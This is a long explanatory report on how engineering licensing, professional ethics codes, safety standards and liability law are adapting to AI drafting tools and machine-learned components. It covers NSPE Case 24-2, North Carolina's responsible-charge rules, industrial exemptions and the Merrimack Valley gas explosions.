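# How licensed engineering professions are adapting codes and liability to machine learning components

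## How do licences, standards and liability make engineers answerable?

Engineers answer for the safety of their work in three main ways. Licensing law and codes of conduct bind individuals and determine who may practise and who loses that right. Technical safety standards govern how a company specifies, builds and tests a system. Liability law determines who pays when somebody is hurt. The three developed separately, and countries combine them differently. A bridge designer in North Carolina works mostly under licensing law and codes of conduct, while a car company's braking team works mostly under safety standards and liability law.

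Licences, standards and liability are all based on the assumption that a person specified the design and can explain why it works. This is only partly true of a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a person wrote. People choose the data and the training method, but nobody writes down the behaviour that results.

### Licences, seals and responsible charge

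Each US state licenses its own engineers. The boards of all states and territories coordinate through a national council, NCEES, whose *Model Rules* (2022) give them a common text to work from, so North Carolina's law is typical in outline. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *Engineering and Land Surveying* chapter, it is a misdemeanour to practise engineering, or offer to, without a licence. The definition of practice covers work that takes engineering education and experience to do adequately, from consultation to the design of machines and structures, so far as it involves "safeguarding life, health or property". The main exemption is the *industrial exemption*, which lets employees of manufacturers and utilities do much engineering work unlicensed.

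To get a licence, an engineer usually needs an accredited engineering degree, two examinations and at least four years of progressively more responsible experience. The licence gives the engineer a personal, non-transferable right to practise. Firms need a licence too, but it does not relieve their individual engineers of responsibility for design and supervision.

An engineering licence comes with a *seal*, a stamp that bears the engineer's name and licence number. The engineer must sign and seal final drawings, specifications, plans and reports. The seal certifies that a document is the engineer's final work, unless the document carries a warning to the public such as "Preliminary - Do not use for construction". It links the document to a named engineer who can lose their licence, but it does not guarantee that a bridge will stand.

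Sealing works only if the document stays unchanged. *Notice of Text* (2026), a proposed amendment from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (NCBELS), contains the full sealing rule. An engineer must describe and date any revision made after sealing, and a revision made under someone else's charge needs its own seal. A digital signature must become invalid if any data in the document changes. Even three-dimensional building models are hard to fit to these requirements. The board's chair, Brenda Moore, wrote in NCBELS's *North Carolina Bulletin* (2025) that engineers still seem to convert the model to flat drawings before they seal anything.

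An engineer may seal only work over which he or she had *responsible charge*. The statute defines this as "direct control and personal supervision", which is too short to settle many disputes, and NCBELS's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), in the text that took effect in May 2024, fill it out. An engineer who delegates must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must meet four conditions:

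- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, while it is in progress as well as at the end;
- know its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements personally;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show command of them;
- accept full responsibility.

The engineer bears the burden of proof and must keep calculations and records showing that these conditions were met. The first condition does the most to prevent rubber-stamping. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, likewise says that someone who reviews drawings after others have prepared them, without helping to develop the design, was not in responsible charge. States word their definitions differently, and the Alabama Administrative Code adds "legal responsibility" for the work.

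Until May 2024, North Carolina also limited an engineer's responsible charge to his or her own employees, as the board's counsel explained in *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (Tripp, 2024). The test is now whether the engineer has knowledge and control of the work, whoever employs the people doing it. This test is more useful when a machine does some of the work, because a machine is not an employee.

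### What a board can do to an engineer

Anyone can file written charges against a licensee. The licensing board may dismiss the charges as unfounded or trivial, or settle them informally. Otherwise it holds a hearing and votes. It can reprimand the engineer, order further education or re-examination, suspend or revoke the licence, and impose a fine of up to $5,000. The engineer can appeal to the courts. The governor appoints the board's four engineers, three land surveyors and two members of the public.

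The fine is small for most firms. Losing a licence is more serious, but the board uses that penalty fairly sparingly. In one case in the 2025 bulletin, a California-based engineer had sealed work done outside his responsible charge, made untrue statements to the board because he had not looked into the circumstances, and knowingly associated with an unlicensed practice. He received a reprimand, a $2,500 penalty and an ethics course. Another engineer lost his licence after a similar sealing offence, but he had also violated a board order and failed to cooperate with the board's investigation, so his case doesn't show that revocation is the usual penalty.

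The board had 41,369 licensees in December 2025, about 82% of them engineers and the rest surveyors and firms, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a slide presentation by its assistant executive director (Evans, 2026). It had 164 cases in fiscal 2025. Individual engineers were the subject of 29% of them, or roughly one case for every 700 licensed engineers, and people without a licence were the subject of 35%. Members of the public brought 40% of the cases and the board only 12%, so discipline depends heavily on somebody noticing and reporting a problem. Evans also described a national rise in forged seals, often by freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr who issue plans under real engineers' licence numbers.

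The North Carolina board's rules also impose positive duties. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers the public, the engineer must inform the employer, the client, other affected parties and any appropriate regulator of the possible consequences. The NSPE code of ethics, reprinted in NSPE's *Ethics Reference Guide* (2021), includes a similar duty under the general canon that engineers "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". NSPE is a private society and its code is for its members, whereas the board's rules legally bind every licensee in the state.

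### Canada and the UK

Canada also licenses engineers by statute, through provincial and territorial regulators, and licensed engineers use the title P.Eng. The regulators issue practice guidance as well as licences. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, addresses its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) to both individual professionals and permit holders, the firms it authorises to practise.

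In the UK, by contrast, anyone may call themselves an engineer, and Engineering Council's *FAQs* call regulating such a common word "totally impractical". The law protects only specific titles, such as Chartered Engineer, which the Engineering Council grants to people who pass a peer assessment. Engineers can generally practise without registering, according to Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK*, but certain safety-critical jobs are restricted, including dam engineering, aircraft maintenance and railway signalling. The council argues that wider restrictions could stifle innovation and would probably look anti-competitive, though it would support more specialist registers where someone can justify them.

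Fire engineering is about to become such an exception because of the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The inquiry into the fire drew attention to the lack of consistent formal requirements for practising as a fire engineer. The UK government's *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025) committed ministers to regulate both the title and the function by law. The protected function would centre on a building's fire safety strategy, much as American practice centres on the sealed drawing. The reform needs an act of Parliament, and the government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) still listed it as in progress, with a transitional board of experts newly in place to advise on it.

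A British engineer with no registration has no licence to lose and is held to account mostly by the employer, sector-specific safety law and the courts. Roughly the same is true of an American engineer who works under the industrial exemption.

### Safety standards and integrity levels

A safety standard is a document that sets out how to develop or test a kind of system so that it is acceptably safe. Private bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish most of them. Committees of experts write the drafts, and many of these experts work for companies that will have to apply the standard. National standards bodies then vote on the drafts. Revising a standard takes years.

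A standard has no legal force of its own. It gains force when a legislature or regulator writes it into a rule, when a regulator accepts it as a *means of compliance* (a recognised way of showing that a rule has been met), or when a customer puts it into a contract. Courts can also treat it as evidence of what careful engineers do. Professional codes can require engineers to follow it too. Under NSPE's code, engineers may approve only documents that conform to applicable standards.

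Many of these standards deal with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Their requirements get stricter with the *integrity level*, since it would be wasteful to develop a seat heater as carefully as a brake. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. In aviation, development assurance levels (DAL) go from E to A, with A the strictest.

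The road vehicle scheme is the easiest to follow. Engineers list how a function could go wrong and rate each hazard on three scales: how severe the injuries could be (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avert the harm (1 to 3). The standard's lookup table gives the same result as adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, a braking fault that could kill, could matter in everyday driving, and would leave most drivers unable to avoid the harm scores 3 + 4 + 3, which gives D. If most drivers could still avoid the harm by steering or braking, the last score drops to 2 and the level to C.

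The parts that carry out the function then inherit its integrity level, which determines the required or recommended methods for specification, review, coding and testing. Higher levels call for more methods and stricter ones. Standards also set numerical failure-rate targets for random hardware faults. For software, an integrity level describes how carefully the work was done, not how often the finished program fails. The inference from careful work to a low failure rate rests on experience with software that people wrote line by line.

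### Negligence and strict liability

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. A professional is judged by the *standard of care*, the skill and diligence that a reasonably competent member of the profession would show, and courts usually hear other engineers testify about what that was. A bad outcome is not enough to prove negligence, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Following common practice is not always a defence. In a well-known US case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most of the trade did not use radios.

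Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury the defect causes, however careful the maker was. California's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1963, in a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head, and most other US states followed. The injured person must still prove a defect in the manufacture of one item, the design of the whole line or the warnings. Design defects are the most difficult, because many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings back much of the argument about whether the maker was careful. Strict liability generally applies to products and not to professional services, so a car maker can be strictly liable for a defective car, while a consulting engineer's liability for a drawing depends on negligence. Whether software by itself counts as a product depends on the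 statute and the court.

### What a learned component is

Some cars brake automatically when they detect a pedestrian on camera. Each camera frame reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, with one or more per pixel. Engineers tried for years to write rules for which grids show a pedestrian, with limited success. The modern detector is instead a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*.

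*Training* sets the weights. Developers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, run the function on them, and compute a single number, the loss $L(w)$, for how wrong the answers are with weights $w$. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w),$$

where $\nabla L(w)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this a great many times. In the car the weights normally stay fixed and the function just runs on new frames, which is *inference*. For each candidate pedestrian it returns a box and a confidence score, and an engineer has set a threshold above which the car will brake. With a low threshold the car brakes for shadows; with a high one it misses people.

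People use their judgement to decide which images to collect, how to label them, what to count as an error and where to set the threshold. But the code contains no definition of a pedestrian that a reviewer could check. Developers therefore test the detector on images kept out of training to estimate its *generalisation*, which is how well it performs on new images.

That estimate holds for inputs like the test images. If developers gathered those in dry daylight, a miss rate of one in a thousand is little guide to how the detector will perform on a snowy evening, or when someone pushes a bicycle across a dark road. The inputs can also drift after the sale, as fashions change or a garage fits a slightly different windscreen. This *change in input data* (specialists call it distribution shift) can make a detector worse even though its weights and code have not changed since approval.

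### AI as a tool, and AI in the product

People tend to discuss AI in engineering as one subject, but there are two cases here and the rules treat them very differently.

In the first case, an engineer uses AI to produce a design. For example, a language model drafts the calculations for a retaining wall, and the engineer checks them and seals the drawings. The finished wall contains no AI, and the output is an ordinary engineering document, so the licensing rules apply without much difficulty. Under those rules, the question is whether the engineer was in responsible charge. NCBELS's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) even call for the licensee to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". For a retaining wall, this is demanding but possible. If the wall fails, the likely claim is in negligence against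 the engineer and the firm.

In the second case the product itself contains a learned component, such as the pedestrian detector. The customer buys the trained weights, which keep producing decisions for years in places the developer never saw. The board did not write its reproducibility test for this situation, and no engineer could pass it, since nobody can independently calculate what millions of weights should output for the next camera frame. There may also be no sealed document and no licensed engineer, so accountability depends mostly on safety standards and product liability.

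The two cases can meet in one project. A licensed engineer who lays out a warehouse might specify a bought-in camera system that stops the forklifts when someone walks in front of them. The engineer seals the layout but was not involved in training the detector. Engineers already rely on suppliers in this way. They specify relief valves and relays without supervising the factory, and trust the manufacturer's certificate that the part meets a standard. A learned component's certificate is only as good as the standard behind it, and committees wrote the main standards for parts whose behaviour somebody had specified.

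## What do professional codes require of an engineer who uses AI?

An engineer who uses a language model to draft a report or lay out plans must still meet the ordinary rules on competence, responsible charge and confidentiality. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on how the society's code applies to particular facts, worked through an example in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The board's opinions are useful mainly for their reasoning. The board cannot take away anyone's licence, and NSPE warns in *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that the opinions are not legal advice.

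### Case 24-2

Client W hired Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, to write a report on an organic compound that had emerged as a possible contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The report was to include an analysis of groundwater data from the site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but lacked confidence in writing, and had relied on a mentor to review drafts. The mentor had just retired, so Engineer A turned to AI software, including a drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

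For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information and got a draft after a few prompts. The engineer checked it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and running phrases through a search engine to make sure the software had not copied them, then adjusted some wording, marked the report as a draft and sealed it. Engineer A gave the AI-generated plans only a cursory review and made a few changes to suit the site. Neither document mentioned AI. The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

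The board answered three questions:

1. Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? Partly. Engineer A knew the subject and verified the text, but had entered private client information without permission and had left out technical citations.
2. Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given a high-level review? Using such a tool is not unethical in itself, but Engineer A used it without keeping responsible charge, and that was unethical.
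3. Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? No, unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

All of this came from existing provisions of the code. Sections I.2 and II.2.a confine engineers to work they are qualified to do, and Engineer A was qualified. Section II.2.b forbids signing documents not prepared under the engineer's "direction and control". The board held that the report met this requirement, and that Engineer A "risked violating" it by relying on the AI-generated plans without thorough verification. Its firmer finding on the plans was that Engineer A had not kept responsible charge. That breaks state licensing law, which section III.8.a tells engineers to obey. The errors in the plans also conflicted with the duty to protect the public. The board saw no deception under section I.5, because the engineer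 had not misrepresented any qualifications and the AI-generated text was accurate. (The stated facts mention a seal only on the report, but the second conclusion assumes one on the plans too.)

The board's reasoning on confidentiality is weaker. Section II.1.c forbids revealing a client's information without consent, and the board treated uploading data to an "open-source interface" as nearly the same as putting it in the public domain. But "open source" describes the licence on a program's code. An engineer can run an open-source model on an office computer without sending data to anyone, while a closed commercial service may keep every prompt. The board would have done better to ask who receives the data and what they may do with it. Its conclusion still holds for any tool that sends client data outside the firm.

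### From drafting software to AI

The board's willingness to accept checked work goes back to a dispute over Case 86-2, which did not involve computers. The chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans prepared by staff he trusted, because he had too many projects to check each one in detail. The board found this unethical, reading "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to carry out every task in preparing a drawing before sealing it. Many engineers objected that firms did not work that way.

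In Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, the board largely abandoned its stricter position, although it called the change a clarification. It now allowed an engineer to seal plans prepared by others if the engineer had checked and reviewed them "in some detail", because the code should not impose an impossible standard. On that basis, engineers could seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting and design software, whether they or their staff had operated it. The board already expected AI next, and worried that engineers would use such systems as a crutch. A later opinion, NSPE's *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings*, repeats the point about impossible standards, so the 1990 compromise is still part of the board's thinking.

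NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, added the limit that software cannot give its user competence. A chemical engineer with no experience designing facilities received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that let users design a highway by pointing and clicking. He ordered it and began offering design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill.

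Case 24-2 draws on both opinions. Engineer A, unlike the chemical engineer, knew the field, so the result depended on how well Engineer A had directed and checked the work. The comparison with drafting software is limited, because in 1990 the software mostly drew what somebody had decided. A modern AI tool also fills in content, and it can leave out a safety feature without anyone having decided to. The board's comparison to an engineering intern is better. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints for the intern, challenges the intern's work, and accepts it only after understanding it. But an intern can usually explain why a valve is missing, while a model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the drawing.

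### Does checking a finished draft count as responsible charge?

Under NSPE's position statement on responsible charge, reviewing finished documents is not enough, and the board quoted this definition against Engineer A's plans. Yet it found that the report was under the engineer's direction and control because Engineer A had thoroughly reviewed it, cross-checked it and adjusted the text, all after the software had written the draft.

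Engineer A did more than review, which could reconcile the two findings. The engineer gathered the source material, wrote the prompts and knew the site well. But the engineer was nearly as involved in the plans, supplying the information and adjusting the result.

A more promising explanation is that the report's AI-written text contained few engineering decisions. The client found the introduction, which covered how the compound is made and used, exceptionally polished, but the groundwater analysis needed minor grammatical corrections. This suggests that Engineer A wrote the analysis and the software wrote the background. A reviewer can do a good job of checking a finished description of a chemical against the literature, which is quite different from checking somebody else's design. However, the board did not make this argument, and according to the stated facts, the software drafted the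 whole report.

The board seems to have applied two tests. It judged the report by the code's phrase "direction and control", which a detailed check has satisfied since 1990, and the plans by the stricter definition of responsible charge. Engineer A also sealed the report, so the stricter definition should have applied to both. The documents differed mainly in how well Engineer A checked them. An engineer who checked AI-generated plans as carefully as Engineer A checked the report would probably satisfy the board but still not meet the position statement as written.

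State boards matter more here because they enforce responsible charge as law. NCBELS applies its usual rule to AI, so a licensee must direct the work while it is in progress. That rule is awkward to apply when a model produces a complete set of plans in a minute, which leaves little work in progress to direct. An engineer could comply by splitting up the task, first settling the loads and constraints, then having the software propose a layout, and checking that layout before asking for details.

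Engineers could meet North Carolina's reproducibility condition for a retaining wall but, if it is taken literally, not for every design. They have long relied on structural analysis programs that solve thousands of equations at once. Nobody could reproduce those results by hand, so engineers check them with simpler calculations and known cases. The condition is a reasonable guard against engineers sealing work they don't understand if the board accepts the same kind of checking for AI. Requiring full reproduction would set the kind of impossible standard that NSPE retreated from in 1990.

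### Must the engineer tell the client?

Case 24-2 is plainly inconsistent about whether engineers must disclose their use of AI. In its discussion, the board found that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under section III.9, which requires engineers to give credit where it is due. It relied on an earlier case about acknowledging other people's contributions. In its conclusion, however, the board compared AI to other design software and found no professional or ethical obligation to disclose it.

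The conclusion is the better reading of section III.9, which protects people whose work someone else might pass off as their own. A software tool has no claim to credit. If there is a good reason to tell clients about the tool, it is that they may want to check the work differently or keep their data out of the tool. The board came close to this reason when it observed that disclosure could have prevented misunderstandings with Client W, but it did not make disclosure a duty.

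In some cases, the confidentiality rule effectively requires engineers to disclose their use of AI anyway. An engineer must ask the client's permission before putting the client's private data into an outside AI service, and can hardly ask without revealing the plan to use AI. So the engineer can stay silent only if the tool runs inside the firm, the task involves no confidential information, or the client has already agreed to such sharing.

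Disclosure within the firm matters too. Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, gives students a scenario in which a senior engineer suspects that a junior used AI for a design, although every member size looks reasonable. In North Carolina, the senior engineer would have to find out what the junior entered before sealing the design, because the board expects licensees to have complete oversight of the data inputs. Clayton also asked 22 students, before a class discussion, whether using AI as an engineer would violate the NSPE code. About 68% mentioned human responsibility for the work and only 18% mentioned acknowledging the AI. One small class is weak evidence about practising engineers, but Clayton concludes from the exercise that the profession needs clearer norms on acknowledgement.

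### What other bodies require or advise

Much of the other guidance is advisory but often restates binding duties. North Carolina's guidelines interpret enforceable board rules. Under them, licensees should use AI only on projects they are already competent to do, should keep records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures, and must keep the data they supply secure. The guidelines do not require licensees to inform clients. Engineers may need outside help to meet them. In NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), board chair Brenda Moore suggested that engineers in responsible charge work with AI specialists to develop methods for reviewing and documenting AI output. Other states' boards can apply their own responsible charge rules in the same way, and many of those rules resemble the definition in NCEES's model law.

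The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), a membership body, maintains in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement or be held accountable, but it gives no instructions on disclosure, confidentiality or records. ASCE's general counsel, Tara Hoke, is more specific in a column reprinted by IIBEC as *Mishandling AI Tools Puts Engineers at Risk for Ethics Violations* (2025). She argues that engineers have an ethical duty to investigate what an AI tool can do, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its trainers found real patient records too messy and used hypothetical cases instead, so the system largely reflected the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital. In one test it recommended a drug linked to severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient with a history of severe bleeding.

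Hoke credits doctors' careful judgement for the absence of any reported harm to patients. That may be right, but by Hoke's own account the system mostly confirmed treatments doctors had already chosen, so it had few chances to mislead them. Hoke's discussion of training data is more useful to engineers, because competence with an AI tool includes knowing what kinds of cases its developers trained it on, and a vendor may not reveal this.

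The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), which represents firms, has also issued guidelines. ACEC stresses that the guidelines are neither requirements nor part of any design professional's standard of care. The disclaimer makes sense because a claimant might otherwise cite them in a negligence case.

Europe's federation of national engineering bodies, Engineers Europe, has produced more practical advice. Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026), in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, sort uses of AI into three tiers:

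- For low-risk uses, such as tidying text, a basic review is enough.
- For medium-risk uses, such as drafting technical summaries, a competent engineer should review the output and compare it with known data, calculations or standards.
- For high-risk uses, which include anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements or formal sign-off, engineers should carry out formal verification and validation, trace the output to its sources and get an independent review.

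Engineer A's plans clearly belonged in the top tier but got less checking than the middle tier requires. The report was a technical summary and got roughly the checking the middle tier requires, but sealing it arguably moved it into the top tier. Under this scheme, Engineer A would have needed another reviewer to replace the retired mentor, no matter how carefully Engineer A checked the work. NSPE's board noted the mentor's absence but did not require a replacement.

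In Canada, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the British Columbia regulator, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) as a practice advisory. Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) put a recommended approach to AI before its council in September 2025 (*572 council agenda*, 2025). PEO has adopted the British Columbia advisory as a guideline, reminding Ontario engineers that they must follow Ontario's statutes and code of ethics instead of British Columbia's. The guideline from PEGNL, the Newfoundland and Labrador regulator, includes examples of appropriate and inappropriate uses of AI.

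In Alberta, the type of document affects how guidance can be used in discipline. APEGA, the province's engineering regulator, issued its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) as a practice notice, a category for general advice on emerging issues. It also publishes practice standards, against which its statutory boards can assess an engineer's conduct, according to its annual report. The notice was not written as a benchmark for a disciplinary panel, but an engineer who ignores it could still face discipline for breaching the underlying professional obligations.

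The UK's professional institutions have mostly relied on general duties. *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026), from the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering, covers competence and confidentiality and mentions AI by name, but it describes its contents as principles, "not rules". The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) does have binding rules for its members. Under its updated code, they may take on only work they are competent to do and must ensure the same of anyone they supervise. ICE (2026) cites the rise of AI as a reason for members to know the code. The building services engineers' institution, CIBSE, set up a working group that included engineers, architects and an AI lawyer (CIBSE Journal, *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*). This led to a position statement on AI's opportunities, risks and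 safeguards, reported in November by Traviss (2026) in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*.

Applicants for the Engineering Council's professional titles can have a language model write their whole application, including experience they may never have had. The Council's *AI in the education sector* describes work with the Science Council on guidance to help assessors spot this, and says the Engineering Council is considering AI guidance for registered engineers.

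Surveyors have gone further than most of these engineering bodies. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), which took effect as a professional standard in March 2026. Members and regulated firms must comply with such standards (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*). A profession can evidently write binding rules on AI while the technology is still changing, although RICS left out technical detail and plans regular reviews.

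The table compares five of the texts.

| Text | Force | Competence | Checking | Telling the client | Confidentiality | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE, Case 24-2 | Ethics opinion | Only work the engineer is qualified for | At least as strict as for human work | Optional unless the contract requires it | Client's consent before sharing private data | Technical citations |
| NCBELS guidelines | Interpret binding rules | Needed before using AI on a project | During the work and at the end; output reproducible without AI | No stated duty | Secure handling of data | Inputs, outputs, methods and validation |
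| ASCE policy | Society's position | Licensed engineer's judgement is irreplaceable | No procedure | No stated duty | No stated duty | No stated duty |
| Cortis and colleagues | Advice | Working understanding of the tools | Three tiers by risk | No stated duty | Data protection law and contracts | AI use, traced to sources |
| Royal Academy of Engineering principles | Principles | Work within current competence | Objective testing of evidence | General duty of openness | General duty | No stated duty |

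### Disciplinary cases

Clayton notes that state boards regularly cite engineers whose violations stem partly from poor technical knowledge of their design software. Clayton does not describe any of these as AI cases, and neither Case 24-2 nor North Carolina's guidelines mentions an engineer disciplined for using AI. A board would not need a special AI rule to act. If Engineer A had sealed the faulty plans in North Carolina, the board could have charged the engineer with sealing work without responsible charge.

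Disciplinary records may also not show AI use, because boards rely on complaints and a client who finds a misaligned dimension cannot tell what produced it. If engineers don't have to disclose AI use, a board might never learn of it unless an investigator asked for the engineer's working records.

### How much of this applies to learned components?

Most of this guidance is about AI as an engineer's tool. North Carolina's guidelines cover AI used to provide engineering and surveying services, and Cortis and colleagues mainly discuss reports, inspection records and analysis. An engineer deciding whether a camera system is reliable enough to stop a forklift would find little help there on how many test images to require, which lighting conditions to cover, or what to do if the warehouse changes its workers' uniforms.

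The UK principles also cover the systems that engineers design, build and maintain, through to disposal. Under them, engineers should consider the risks of AI and autonomous technology as far as is reasonably practicable. This would apply to the developer of a pedestrian detector, but the principles include no test of whether the detector is good enough.

In a separate, more detailed position statement on AI systems, NSPE calls for rigorous verification, testing and continuous monitoring, and wants upgrades held to the same standard of care as the original launch. That last demand would matter a good deal for a model whose developer retrains it every few months. NSPE also wants users to be able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, which is hard to achieve for a detector with millions of weights. It believes that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct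 impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. NSPE cannot impose this on the developers, many of whom are neither its members nor licensed engineers.

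## Does anyone need a licence to build a safety-critical learned component?

People in the United States usually don't need a licence to build a safety-critical learned component. Most people who build pedestrian detectors, flight software or medical device software work for the company that sells the product, and the industrial exemption lets them do engineering work without a licence. Canada's written rules are stricter, but its regulators have had trouble applying them to software.

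### The industrial exemption

Texas has one of the clearest exemptions. *Tex. Occ. Code Section 1001.057* exempts a company and its full-time employees from the licensing law when they research, develop, design or service the company's own products, which can include computer software, firmware and semiconductors. The weights of a trained detector are presumably software, so a car company in Texas can develop a detector without a licensed engineer.

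The wording of exemptions varies between states. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 81R* exempts employees of corporations engaged in "manufacturing, research or development operations" when they work on their employer's products. It doesn't mention software, but it would probably cover a company that only trains models. Bracken, an engineer who has written about Florida's rules, says the state exempts manufacturers' in-house engineers and engineers at defence, space and aerospace companies.

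Under these rules, whether an engineer needs a licence depends on who employs them, however dangerous the product. A brake engineer employed by a Texas car company needs no licence, but a consulting firm doing the same work for that company must register with the Texas Board of Professional Engineers.

The usual argument for exempting engineers who work for companies is that licensing protects people who hire an engineer directly and cannot judge the engineer's competence. A car buyer deals with a company, which employs other engineers to check the work and pays if the car is defective. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, also argued that without an exemption engineers would need licences in several states, which would add cost without benefiting the public. NSPE (2014) wants states to phase the exemptions out for anyone in responsible charge of work that could affect public safety.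 NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain from wider licensing. It has made little progress. By its own count, 53 states and territories allow some kind of exemption.

The Texas exemption has two limits that could matter for learned components. First, a licensed engineer who builds a manufactured product into a client's facility may insist that the manufacturer have a licensed engineer seal the plans or specifications. An engineer laying out a warehouse could therefore demand a seal on the camera system that stops the forklifts, although the supplier might refuse and give up the order. Second, the Texas board can require by rule that licensed engineers design and seal certain products used by the public, where public safety makes this necessary. On its face, this would let the board require a seal on pedestrian detectors without a new statute, but the board would then have to decide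 what "responsible charge" means for a training run.

### The Merrimack Valley explosions

The best-known case against the exemption is a gas accident in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts. On 13 September 2018, fires and explosions in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover killed one person, sent at least 21 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast-iron main that supplied homes at about 0.5 pounds per square inch. The gas came from a system at about 75 pounds per square inch through automatic valves called regulators, which opened wider whenever the pressure in the main fell. They measured this pressure through small sensing lines that were still attached to the old main. When the crew disconnected the old main, its pressure dropped, the regulators opened fully, and high-pressure gas flowed into the neighbourhood. Each station had a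 backup regulator, but it measured pressure in the same main, so it failed too.

The crew had followed its instructions, which did not mention the sensing lines. The field engineer who prepared the plans had no licence, had not looked at the drawings that showed the lines, and knew little about what would happen without the lines. The department that maintained the regulators never reviewed the project, because the field engineer didn't think the work affected that department. Massachusetts exempted utilities from licensing, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plans.

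Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, issued an urgent report, *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). It concluded that a review by every department and a licensed engineer's seal would probably have caught the omission. It recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for utilities and require a seal on their engineering drawings.

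The evidence for the seal itself is mixed. According to NTSB's final report, two of the company's engineers who had to sign off on the project held licences. A construction leader knew that somebody had to move the sensing lines, and had emailed the pressure-regulator department about it, but still signed all three reviews without objecting, so another signature would have added little. However, neither licensed engineer was in responsible charge. An engineer who had to show command of the whole design would have had a reason to ask how the regulators measured pressure, and somebody in the company could have answered. NTSB also found that a formal analysis of how the system could fail would have revealed the problem, and a company can require such an analysis without employing licensed engineers.

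Massachusetts changed its law within seven weeks of the recommendation. The Massachusetts General Court's *An Act ensuring the safety and soundness* (2018) requires a licensed engineer's stamp on gas company plans for work that could pose a material risk to public safety, and lets the state's utilities department decide which work qualifies. NiSource, Columbia Gas's parent company, drew up its own list of jobs that need a stamp, which includes any that change the system's pressure and leaves out routine ones such as standard service lines. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities (2021) later added that the engineer must know the company's pipelines and procedures well enough to review its plans effectively. This requirement addresses the weakness the accident exposed better than the stamp alone does.

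NTSB also asked every other state with such an exemption to end it for gas projects. NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reports that letters went to the governors of the 31 states NTSB first counted. NTSB's corrected report lists 34. But the recommendation and the new law covered only gas projects. Massachusetts left its exemption for manufacturers' employees unchanged, so a company there can still develop a learned component for a car or an insulin pump without a licensed engineer.

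### Attempts to license software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas board recognised software engineering as a field in which it could license people. In Speed, *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?*, one of the board's officials explained that, as a result, only licensed engineers could offer engineering services or use the title without restriction. The board asked two computing societies to help it plan an examination. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), voted against licensing in May 1999 and a year later left the joint committee that was working on it. ACM's council thought that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, and that nobody yet knew enough to give that guarantee.

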